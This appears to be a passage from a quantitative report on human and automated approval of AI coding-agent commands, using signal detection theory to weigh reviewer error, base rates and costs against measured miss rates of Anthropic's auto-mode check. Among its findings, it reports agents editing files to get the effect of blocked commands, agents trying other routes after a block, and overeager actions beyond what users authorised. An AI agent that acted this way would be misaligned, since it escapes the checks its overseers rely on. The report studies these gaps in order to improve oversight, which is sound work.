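Psychologists have studied the effect of base rates most closely in visual search. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Expert mammographers show it too. They missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

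Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with photographs of objects and asked people to find a tool among them. The table shows the results for the ten people who took the ordinary version, with d′ and c calculated from the published error rates.

| Displays with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
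| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, and the shift in criterion accounts for the whole rise in misses. The match is closer than expected from so little data, since each false alarm rate is based on fewer than ten mistakes. However, the wider literature shows the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations of the spread between people and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professional searchers shifted their criteria about as much as novices did.

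The average shift may be an overestimate, because small studies tended to report larger effects. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, and few experiments went below 1%, so there is little evidence about approval prompts where only 1 command in 1,000 is bad.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. A reviewer who approves everything while daydreaming loses hits and false alarms in the same proportion. That doesn't match Fleck and Mitroff's results, where hits fell by about a quarter between the first row and the last and false alarms fell by more than 90%, but mind wandering could well explain the misses of a developer at the end of a long day. A reviewer with d′ = 2 and the best criterion for a bad-command rate of 1 in 1,000, who daydreams through half the prompts, would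 catch 46% of bad commands and reject 13% of good ones. Those rates give a measured d′ of 1.0 and c of 0.6, so a team might blame the reviewer's skill and leniency when the cause is the number of prompts.

Some misses happen because people press the wrong key. The other ten people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%. Almost all their corrections fixed misses. An approval prompt could similarly hold an approved command for a few seconds and show a cancel button. This would help a developer who realises what the command was just after clicking, but it would do little for the branch deletion, where nothing on the screen looks wrong. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, notes that later studies found only a marginal benefit from allowing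 corrections in difficult searches.

### How reviewers learn the base rate

Feedback can change which way people's criteria shift when targets become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People who were told after every dot whether they were right became less willing to call a dot blue, while those who got no feedback became more willing. Sensitivity barely changed in either group.

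Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Withholding feedback reverses the shift less often in search tasks. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback after each trial than with none, though the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. They also describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the shift but did not reverse it.

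An approval prompt gives lopsided feedback. A good command that the developer approves works. A rejected command never runs, so the developer seldom learns whether it was bad, and the damage from an approved bad command may surface weeks later. Nearly all the feedback therefore confirms that approving was right, which probably pushes the criterion up. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, so their experiment doesn't settle whether this happens.

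### Rare cells and balanced feedback

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who sort images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. They first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew what share of the cells were blasts. When the share was 10%, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the blasts. They received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, so knowing that blasts are rare seems to be enough to make people miss many of them.

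A majority vote catches fewer targets than a single reviewer would when the average reviewer misses more than half of them. If three people each independently catch a share H, the majority catches H²(3 − 2H). Three reviewers with the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers would catch 5% of bad commands by majority vote. If any one of them could block a command, they would catch about 36%, but false rejections would rise from 3% for a single reviewer to 9%.

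The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blast cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. Users received feedback on a third of the images they saw, which had known answers, and Epping and colleagues set the share of blasts among these at either 20% or 50%. At 20%, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of other cells. At 50%, misses fell, false alarms rose, and the two rates were much closer.

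Balanced feedback may have changed users' incentives as well as their beliefs. Prizes depended only on the images with known answers, which the app mixed at random with the rest. A user in the 50% condition who wanted to win therefore had good reason to act as if half of all cells were blasts, whatever they believed about the images without known answers.

### When the shift is rational

A reviewer should become more lenient as bad commands become rarer, if the stakes stay the same. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, a tenfold fall in the base rate raises the best criterion by 1.15. By this standard, the DiagnosUs users with 20% feedback shifted too little. The midpoints of their error ranges imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.4, while maximizing correct answers would have required a c of about 0.9. Their misses are a problem because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

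Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers were more reluctant to report a tool than they should have been to maximize accuracy. Their criterion at 2% prevalence would suit someone who thought a false alarm more than three times as bad as a miss, even though the instructions compared the task to airport security and stressed that no tool should get through. Some of their misses were slips, so this ratio understates how much they minded missing a tool.

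The loss from a lenient criterion depends on L, the cost of a bad command. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, a criterion of 0.80 is optimal for a reviewer with d′ = 2 when a bad command costs $1,000. Compared with the optimal criterion, it loses $2.23 per command when a bad command costs $10,000, and about $38 when it costs $100,000. The loss is largest when a developer who has grown used to an agent that rarely causes problems keeps the same criterion for production work.

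### Too little weight on the stakes

People adjust their criteria less well to payoffs than to base rates. According to the abstract of a review by Maddox, reproduced on the website Behaviorist Book Club, people's criteria were nearly optimal when one category was more common than the other, but not when one kind of answer had a higher payoff, even when the best criterion was the same in both cases. *I Plan Therefore I Choose* describes a similar result from an experiment with moving dots, in which payoffs influenced choices less than prior probabilities did.

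A wish to be right could explain the difference. Bohil and Maddox (2003) point out in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects* that unequal payoffs, but not unequal base rates alone, separate the criterion that earns the most from the one that gives the most correct answers. When payoffs are unequal, a person who cares about both money and accuracy will set a criterion somewhere between the two.

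This asymmetry matters a great deal for an approval step because the rarity of bad commands and the stakes shift the criterion in opposite directions and nearly cancel. The table shows a reviewer with d′ = 2 who faces 1 bad command in 1,000 and gives each factor only part of its proper weight in ln β. The weights are illustrative.

| Weight on rarity | Weight on stakes | c | H | F | Saving over running everything |
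|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | −0.35 | 91% | 26% | $7.73 |
| Half | Half | −0.17 | 88% | 20% | $7.68 |
| Full | Four fifths | 0.41 | 72% | 8% | $6.72 |
| Full | Half | 1.55 | 29% | 0.5% | $2.77 |

A reviewer who underweights rarity and the stakes equally loses five cents. One who fully accounts for rarity but gives the stakes half their weight loses almost $5 and does worse than a ban, which saves $5.00.

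The evidence on base rates is more mixed than Maddox's summary suggests. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) tested about 200 people in each of five conditions, some of which changed expectations and others rewards. In every condition, criteria moved in the right direction but not far enough. *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories* (Maddox and Bohil, 1998) found the opposite error. The weak response to payoffs is therefore better supported than the base-rate half of the asymmetry.

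Boredom may also keep people from adopting extreme criteria, which would mean giving the same answer almost every time. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* considers this explanation. A reviewer with low sensitivity, however, often does best with such a criterion.

### What the screen shows

A decision aid's design can shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some used one of three designs that gave a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with the AI's help but without a recommendation. People working alone were reluctant to say that a theme was present. The three designs with a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, while the design without one made no significant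 difference. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups.

Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the criterion shift. A hit in this experiment meant confirming a theme, so we can't infer from the lower criterion whether a recommendation would make developers approve more or reject more. Each person also made only 20 judgements, ten of them in training.

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues varied what AI reviewers saw and raised one model's false rejection rate from 58% to 96%. Its 4,551 judgements covered 19 tasks and four levels of detail about the assistant's work, from no account to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the recommendation broke. When the restaurant reviews did not name the restaurant, the false rejection rate across all five models rose from 39% to 60%, while the hit rate stayed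 at 99% or above.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the criterion, and the pooled figures support them, with d′ staying between 2.3 and 2.7. For the most susceptible model, however, the rates imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to 0.7, after the usual correction for small counts. Because its hit rate was at ceiling, the data can't separate the effect of greater suspicion from that of a weaker ability to tell which recommendations were sound.

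In a set where half the recommendations were wrong, the detailed account was worthwhile only if a miss was at least 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, the same change in error rates would be worthwhile only if a bad command cost about $75,000 or more.

The study had no human participants, and people may well react differently from the models. The models always had the evidence on the screen and were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong. A hurried developer who reads "I verified the target branch" may decide not to check, which would lower both hits and false rejections. Hossain's volunteers became more willing to reject actions when they saw more of an agent's history, but they also caught more bad actions, and they were reading a factual record rather than the agent's claims about its own care.

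### Remedies and the parameter they move

Feedback during bursts of frequent targets shifts the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only the bursts with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

An even balance isn't always the right one. Reviewers who learn from examples of which a share q are bad, and who count both errors equally, should settle at a β of (1 − q)/q. This equals β* when

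q = 1/(1 + β*)

In the standing example, q, the share of bad commands in the feedback, is two thirds when 1 command in 1,000 is bad and one sixth when 1 in 10,000 is. If half the commands in the feedback were bad, a reviewer with d′ = 2 would settle at c = 0. At the first base rate, that costs only 21 cents more per command than the best criterion, but at the second it makes review worse than running everything. People adjust their criteria incompletely, so the formula gives only a starting point. These shares are too high for ordinary work, so the examples belong in separate practice sessions. Epping and colleagues likewise advise keeping training items separate from the items used to measure performance.

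Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no did little for individual users on DiagnosUs, but averaging nine people's probabilities gave fewer misses than counting nine votes. Epping and colleagues also corrected each user's probabilities against the images with known answers. Among users with 20% feedback, this raised individual misses to about 60%, and averages of the corrected probabilities were too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. Correcting those averages in the same way brought misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

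The advantage for an approval step is that the team sets the cut-off. A developer who has skewed incentives or gives the stakes too little weight can still rank commands by suspicion, and the team can apply its own L and B to the ranking. The team shouldn't take the stated numbers literally, because the cut-off for rejection in the running example is a probability of 1 in 2,001, and the smallest step on a percentage slider is about 20 times that. Nine readings would also cost 90 cents per command.

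Telling reviewers how bad each kind of error is should shift their criterion, though probably not far enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Maddox and Bohil had more success in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, where people improved when feedback showed them the answer an ideal decision-maker would have given. With this feedback, a developer who rejects a suspicious but harmless deletion in a practice session would learn that rejecting it was correct, whereas ordinary feedback would count the rejection as a mistake and teach the developer to be more lenient.

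Neither kind of information changes who bears the consequences of a decision. If developers approve too readily because rejections put their deadlines at risk, the team has to relax the deadlines or hold developers more accountable for what they approve. Miyazaki cites evidence that people who know others are watching shift their criterion to avoid mistakes. Which mistakes they avoid will depend on which ones the observer complains about.

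Labelling evidence works at least partly by raising sensitivity. When Chen and colleagues marked each review with the restaurant it described, false rejections by the most susceptible model fell from 96% to 65% under the longest account, and its d′ rose from about 0.7 to 2.0. Before the labels, about 60% of the models' stated reasons for false rejections were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With the labels, no model gave that reason. An approval prompt could label each line of a log with the branch or file it concerns.

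Labels did not eliminate the suspicion that long accounts produced. With labels, the same model's false rejection rate still rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the longest. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the agent's account before a susceptible reviewer sees it.

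## Human review alongside an automated check

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks commands in place of the developer. A team can also have a person judge the commands the check flags or recheck the ones it passes. The best criterion differs between these two jobs, even if the on-screen prompt is identical, because the check has already sorted the commands.

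### Two criteria instead of one

Suppose a check flags a share Hₛ of bad commands and a share Fₛ of good ones. Like a reviewer's verdict, a flag multiplies the odds that a command is bad by Hₛ/Fₛ, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − Hₛ)/(1 − Fₛ). A reviewer who knows the check's verdict therefore needs two values of β*, the likelihood ratio at which to reject:

β* after a flag = ((1 − p)/p) × (B/L) × Fₛ/Hₛ

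β* after a pass = ((1 − p)/p) × (B/L) × (1 − Fₛ)/(1 − Hₛ)

Dividing the logarithm of each by d′ gives the two criteria. If the check flags bad commands more often than good ones, the reviewer should be more willing to reject a command after a flag than without any check, and less willing after a pass. A less sensitive reviewer should shift further in both directions.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derive the same pair of criteria for an operator who supervises an automated weapon system by replacing the base rate in the usual formula with the probability of a target given the machine's output. They aim to measure the operator's contribution to the outcome, which they define as the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's output is known. In their numerical example, this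 share drops below 20% when the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when the machine's d′ is more than three times the operator's.

A person's strong impression can still justify overriding a more sensitive machine. In an example from Douer and Meyer (2023), *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, the machine has a d′ of 2.0 and the person 1.5. The probability of a signal is 72% given the machine's alert alone, 1% given the person's observation alone, and 8% given both. At that example's payoffs, the person is right to ignore the alert. In this report's running example, a command should be blocked when the probability reaches 1 in 2,001, which is far below 8%, so the person should uphold the flag.

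The derivation assumes that the reviewer and the check err independently, given whether a command is bad. The reviewer is then no more likely to miss a bad command that the check missed than one the check caught. Douer and Meyer suggest that this assumption may hold when person and machine observe different properties, such as an object's optical and electromagnetic signatures. It is harder to defend when both read the same command line.

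### Anthropic's two stages

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the two stages of its check. A fast filter answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons in writing about the commands the filter flagged. Both stages are language models, but a human reviewer could take the place of the slower one.

The filter alone flagged 8.5% of good commands and missed 6.6% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. The two stages together blocked only 0.4% of good commands but missed 17% of bad ones. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad, the filter flags about 860 of every 10,000 commands, of which 9.3 are bad. The base rate is therefore 1.1% among flagged commands, compared with 0.1% among all commands. The next table shows what a person with d′ = 2 should do with each group in the standing example.

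| Commands | Base rate | β* | c* | H | F | Saving over the better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with no filter | 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 91.1% | 25.7% | $2.72 |
| Flagged | 1 in 92 | 0.045 | −1.55 | 99.5% | 70.7% | $0.75 |
| Passed | 1 in 13,900 | 6.9 | 0.97 | 51.3% | 2.5% | $0.15 |

A reviewer who kept the unaided criterion of −0.35 would lose more in both groups than a fixed rule would. On flagged commands they would lose $11.05 per command, compared with $4.95 for blocking them all. On passed commands they would lose $1.45 per command, compared with $0.72 for running them all.

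The miss rates come from only 52 real actions, and the difference between the filter and the full pipeline is about five actions. A rough 95% interval for the filter's miss rate runs from 2% to 17%. Across that range, the base rate in the flagged group would change only from 1 in 88 to 1 in 103, while the base rate in the passed group would change from 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 5,500. A team therefore knows much less about whether to review the actions a check passes than about how to treat those it flags.

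The table gives the expected loss per 10,000 commands when different reviewers make the final decision on flagged commands and all other commands run. The losses include ten cents for each human review but not the cost of running the models.

| Who decides on flagged commands | 1 in 1,000 bad | 1 in 10,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the filter blocks them all | $10,800 | $4,900 |
| Anthropic's reasoning stage | $17,200 | $1,900 |
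| Weak reviewer (H = 13.6%, F = 3%) | $87,500 | $8,900 |
| Person with d′ = 1, best criterion | $10,900 | $4,300 |
| Person with d′ = 2, best criterion | $10,200 | $2,700 |

The weak reviewer is dangerous in this position because they would approve most of the bad commands that the filter caught. Even a reviewer with d′ = 2 barely improves on automatic blocking at the higher base rate. At the lower base rate, both that reviewer and the reasoning stage are clearly useful, since most flags are false and there is more to gain from releasing good commands.

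In the standing example, where a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the reasoning stage is worth including only when fewer than about 1 command in 2,600 is bad. Above that rate, it is too lenient. Its error rates on flagged commands imply a β of 1.9, which at 1 bad command in 1,000 would be best if a miss were only 47 times as bad as a false rejection.

The flat $5 for a false rejection may be misleading here, however, because the twentieth in a session costs more than the first few. Anthropic says that a false positive usually leads to a single retry, after which the agent finds another way, and that would favour the stricter filter. But three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in a person. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach twenty blocks after about 235 harmless commands, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

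### The same 1,053 commands

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

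If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check wrongly allowed, but they caught only 6. A shortfall this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 200 such studies, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same command. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too, and formulas that assume independence overstate how much the person adds.

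Suppose both the automated check and a person had to approve a command before it could run. The hit rate would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%. With 1 bad command in 1,000, this would stop 0.057 more bad commands per 10,000 commands, which is worth $570. The person would have to review the roughly 9,950 commands that the check passed, at a cost of $995. Rejecting 3% of the good ones would cost another $1,490. The extra approval would therefore lose about $1,900 per 10,000 commands. It would lose about $1,000 even if the person's errors were independent of the check's.

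This arrangement adds little value even at a higher base rate of bad commands. The second approval starts to save money when about 1 command in 230 is bad, but above 1 in 222 a ban saves more. Between those rates, the second approval saves less than a cent per command.

A more sensitive reviewer could be worth having. If errors are independent and the reviewer uses the best criterion for passed commands, a reviewer with a d′ of just over 1.1 breaks even at 1 bad command in 1,000. A person with d′ = 2 would save about $3,600 per 10,000 commands. Most of the groups measured so far had a d′ near 1, so whether review is worthwhile may depend on how good the prompt is.

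The testers' 6 extra catches may also understate what an attentive project owner would contribute. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real actions, the check detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant by it, while a tester facing a clearly dangerous command in an unfamiliar project lacks that knowledge.

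Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on what the pipeline flags.

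### Why an independent test found more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's intent was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%).

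Some misses occur because the check doesn't cover every action. It never received 37% of the actions, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without calling it. Changing the check's criterion cannot catch these actions. Anthropic's reason for allowing such edits is that developers can review them through version control. Ji and colleagues found that agents often edited a file to get the effect of a command they couldn't run. When the task was to clean up old artifacts, the miss rate reached 93%.

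On the 160 actions it judged, the check missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Its hit rate of 29.7% was slightly lower than its false positive rate, and its d′ was about −0.1. A flag on these cases carried essentially no information, so a reviewer should have used the same criterion whether or not the check flagged an action.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. Most commands in ordinary traffic are plainly harmless, such as running a test, and these keep the false positive rate low. If the check blocked 31.9% of ambiguous good commands and no other good commands, an overall rate of 0.4% would mean that about 1 good command in 80 was ambiguous. A benchmark that keeps only the ambiguous commands leaves out the easy ones, so its false positive rate is higher.

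Miss rates depend on the cases in the same way. The figures below come from different versions of the check, tested at different times in 2026, so both the version and the case difficulty vary.

| Bad actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
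| Ambiguous actions that reached the check | 70% |

A team needs the miss rate for its own mix of bad commands. If half of them resembled the planted commands and half resembled the ambiguous ones, the check would miss about 41%. If 1 command in 1,000 is bad and the false positive rate is 0.4%, about 1 in 2,400 passed commands would be bad, compared with 1 in 9,000 if all the bad commands resembled the planted ones. The higher rate would make human review of passed commands considerably more valuable, provided people can judge the ambiguous ones. Testing people on Ji and colleagues' 253 actions would show whether they can.

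Some harm is invisible to both the human reviewer and the automated check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed in a test that used another company's model as the classifier. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a requested database migration also dropped three tables. Both commands were exactly what the user had asked for, so a person reading the prompt would probably have approved them too. The paper's own approver received a report of each command's effects from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, which showed the overwritten file and a database that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. This evidence added about a fifth of a cent per task to the cost of the approver's model, so here it would be much cheaper than a second reader.

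### How good the reviewer has to be

An agent's own confidence can also serve as the screen. *READY or Not* had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence. A policy accepts the answers above some confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

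(share accepted × success rate of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The study assumes a success rate for review, with 90% as the main value. At that rate, an average of 53% of cases must go to review to reach the target. If the rate falls to 80%, the average rises to 76%, which is the 23-point rise mentioned earlier. With perfect reviewers, the average was 39%. A weaker reviewer repairs less of the shortfall on each case, so more cases need review to reach the same target.

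The assumption matters more when the screen sorts cases less well. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4's confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 compared with 0.68, or a d′ of about 0.4 compared with 0.7. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 30%. For the chosen policy to pass the study's statistical test, review would have to succeed at least 80.5% of the time with GPT-5.4 and more than 67.7% of the time with Sonnet 5.

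A single success rate also does not show the reviewer's criterion. Suppose half the reviewed answers are wrong, and that rejecting an answer always reverses it. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a right answer succeeds 90% of the time, as does one who catches every error but rejects 20% of the right answers. These two reviewers would differ greatly in value at an approval prompt.

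An assumed rate of 90% looks optimistic compared with measurements of people checking agents' actions. In Hossain's study, volunteers given the most informative prompt decided correctly 81% of the time when half the actions were bad. Clinicians auditing records may well do better.

### A veto or a vote

Requiring both the check and the person to approve gives each a veto. *Beyond AI advice* proposes a different arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case independently, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. The paper simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and detection of faked videos. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice before making the final decision, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

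The tree's advantage came from how people treated disagreement with the AI. When the AI was right and a person had first answered differently, the person switched in 34% of cases, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because tiebreakers rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, while people receiving advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right 51% of the time.

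For an approval step, the tree amounts to a majority vote among one machine and two people. If the machine's hit rate is Hₛ, each person's is H, and all errors are independent, then

hit rate with vetoes = 1 − (1 − Hₛ)(1 − H)

hit rate with a vote = Hₛ × H × (2 − H) + (1 − Hₛ) × H²

The same formulas give the false rejection rates, with Fₛ and F in place of Hₛ and H. The table shows the results for Anthropic's automated check. The better reviewers have the same rates as Hossain's volunteers with the last prompt, 76% and 14%. Losses are per 10,000 commands, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad, and include ten cents for each human review.

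| Arrangement | H | F | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check alone | 89% | 0.4% | $11,200 |
| Veto, weak reviewer | 90% | 3.4% | $12,200 |
| Vote, weak reviewers | 23% | 0.1% | $78,300 |
| Veto, better reviewer | 97% | 14% | $10,800 |
| Vote, better reviewers | 90% | 2.1% | $11,900 |

Two inattentive reviewers can outvote a good check, and then most bad commands run. With better reviewers, the vote is a reasonable compromise between the two kinds of error, but the standing example doesn't call for a compromise, because a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false rejection. The tree's advantage was in accuracy, which counts both errors equally. The better reviewer's veto saves $400 compared with the check alone if a review costs ten cents. At the 55 cents that Hossain's median decision would cost, the veto loses money.

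It is still worth keeping the reviewer's judgement independent of the check's. Douer and Meyer's two criteria depend on the reviewer knowing how accurate the check is and correctly combining its verdict with their own impression. The advice experiments suggest that people do this poorly. A team could instead hide the flag, ask the reviewer to rate how suspicious each command is, and have software apply the stricter cut-off to flagged commands and the more lenient one to the rest. The queue would have to include some passed commands, because otherwise a command's presence there would reveal that it had been flagged. In the fast-filter example, adding one passed command for each flagged one would double the reviews to about 1,720 per 10,000 commands and cost an extra $86.

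## When removing review is better

The arrangements so far all keep a human reviewer. Unless the law requires one, a team can instead remove the reviewer and either let every command run or forbid them all. The better rule depends on why the review was losing money.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad commands and rejects 10% of good ones. As in the running example, a bad command costs $10,000, a false rejection costs $5, and each review costs ten cents.

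| Why review fails | Condition | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions are too rare | pHL < k | Run everything |
| False rejections cost more than the catches save | pHL < (1 − p)FB | Run everything, or change the criterion |
| Bad actions are too common | p(1 − H)L + k > (1 − p)(1 − F)B | Block everything |

A coding agent may list files thousands of times a day. If 1 in a million of those commands exposes a password, the reviewer's catches save 0.8 cents per command on average, but each review costs 10 cents. Even a perfect reviewer would lose money, so only a much cheaper check could be worth having.

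Installing software packages is riskier, and unfamiliar package names make reviewers suspicious. If 1 installation in 20,000 is bad, catching bad installations saves 40 cents per command, but rejecting good ones costs 50 cents. Review then loses money even if the reviewer's time is free, because the reviewer is too strict for such a low base rate. With the best criterion, which is more lenient, the same reviewer would catch 49% of the bad installations and reject 1.6% of the good ones, saving about seven cents per command after the cost of review.

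Now suppose an update makes the agent confuse the test database with the production one, and 1 in 100 of its database commands is bad. The reviewer's misses cost $20.00 per command, while the good commands they let through are worth only $4.46. The team should block the agent from the database until the fault is fixed. Switching off the prompt and letting every command run would be the worst choice, at a cost of $100 per command.

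Removing review can also be better when neither of the first two conditions holds, because the false rejections and the review cost can together exceed the savings. For this reviewer, that happens when the rate of bad commands is between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 13,300.

### Free information and the power to block

In the package example, reviewing installations loses ten cents per command even though the review is free, which seems to contradict a well-known result in decision theory. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Enough noise makes any source useless, so free information can never be worse than none.

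Applied to a reviewer's verdict, the argument has four premises.

1. The verdict costs nothing.
2. Whoever decides what happens to the command hears the verdict and is free to disregard it.
3. That decision-maker knows how common bad commands are and how often the reviewer rejects good and bad ones.
4. That decision-maker chooses the option with the lowest expected loss to the organisation.

If all four are true, the verdict can't raise the expected loss, because the decision-maker can always do what they would have done without it.

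Suppose the reviewer only advises, and a program decides using the organisation's figures. When 1 installation command in 20,000 is bad, a rejection raises the odds that the command is bad to 1:2,500. Blocking is worthwhile only above 1:2,000, so the program runs the command anyway, and the advice neither helps nor harms.

If the reviewer holds a veto, premise 2 is false, because the organisation can't disregard a rejection. The harm in the database example comes instead from the reviewer's power to approve commands. An approval there lowers the odds only to about 1 to 450, so a program would keep the ban, but the reviewer's approval lets the command run.

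A reviewer with a veto is the decision-maker and can disregard their own weak suspicions, so a veto that took no time or effort would do no harm if the reviewer always used the best criterion. But premises 3 and 4 must then be true of the reviewer, who may misjudge the base rate or face different consequences from the organisation. In the file-listing example, premise 1 fails because looking takes time.

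Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. A veto provides only the first of these. Their account also gives a reason not to turn every reviewer into an adviser, since an adviser whose warnings the team ignores by default has no real power to prevent harm.

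People may not feel free to disregard advice, either. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. Similarly, a team leader who would take the blame for overruling a reviewer's warning might treat the warning almost as a veto. A program that applies a cut-off to the reviewer's suspicion ratings avoids this problem.

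### When a longer look finds more

The calculations so far treat the cost of a review and its hit rate as fixed, but someone who looks for longer will usually find more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a check as a search. If a defect is present, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within t minutes is

H = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Lijo writes q for the error rate and V for the checking time, which are p and t here. Lijo's c is the cost of a defect that gets through, not the criterion, and R is the cost of repairing one that the checker finds. Their difference, c − R, is L, measured in minutes of work. Leaving out the repair cost that every defect incurs anyway, the expected loss is

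t + pLe^(−t/κ)

At the start of a check, each extra minute saves pL/κ minutes of expected harm. If that is less than one, the check isn't worth starting, so checking pays only when p is above κ/L. Above that rate, the gain from another minute shrinks as the search goes on, and the checker should stop when it has fallen to one minute. This gives the best checking time:

t* = κ ln(pL/κ)

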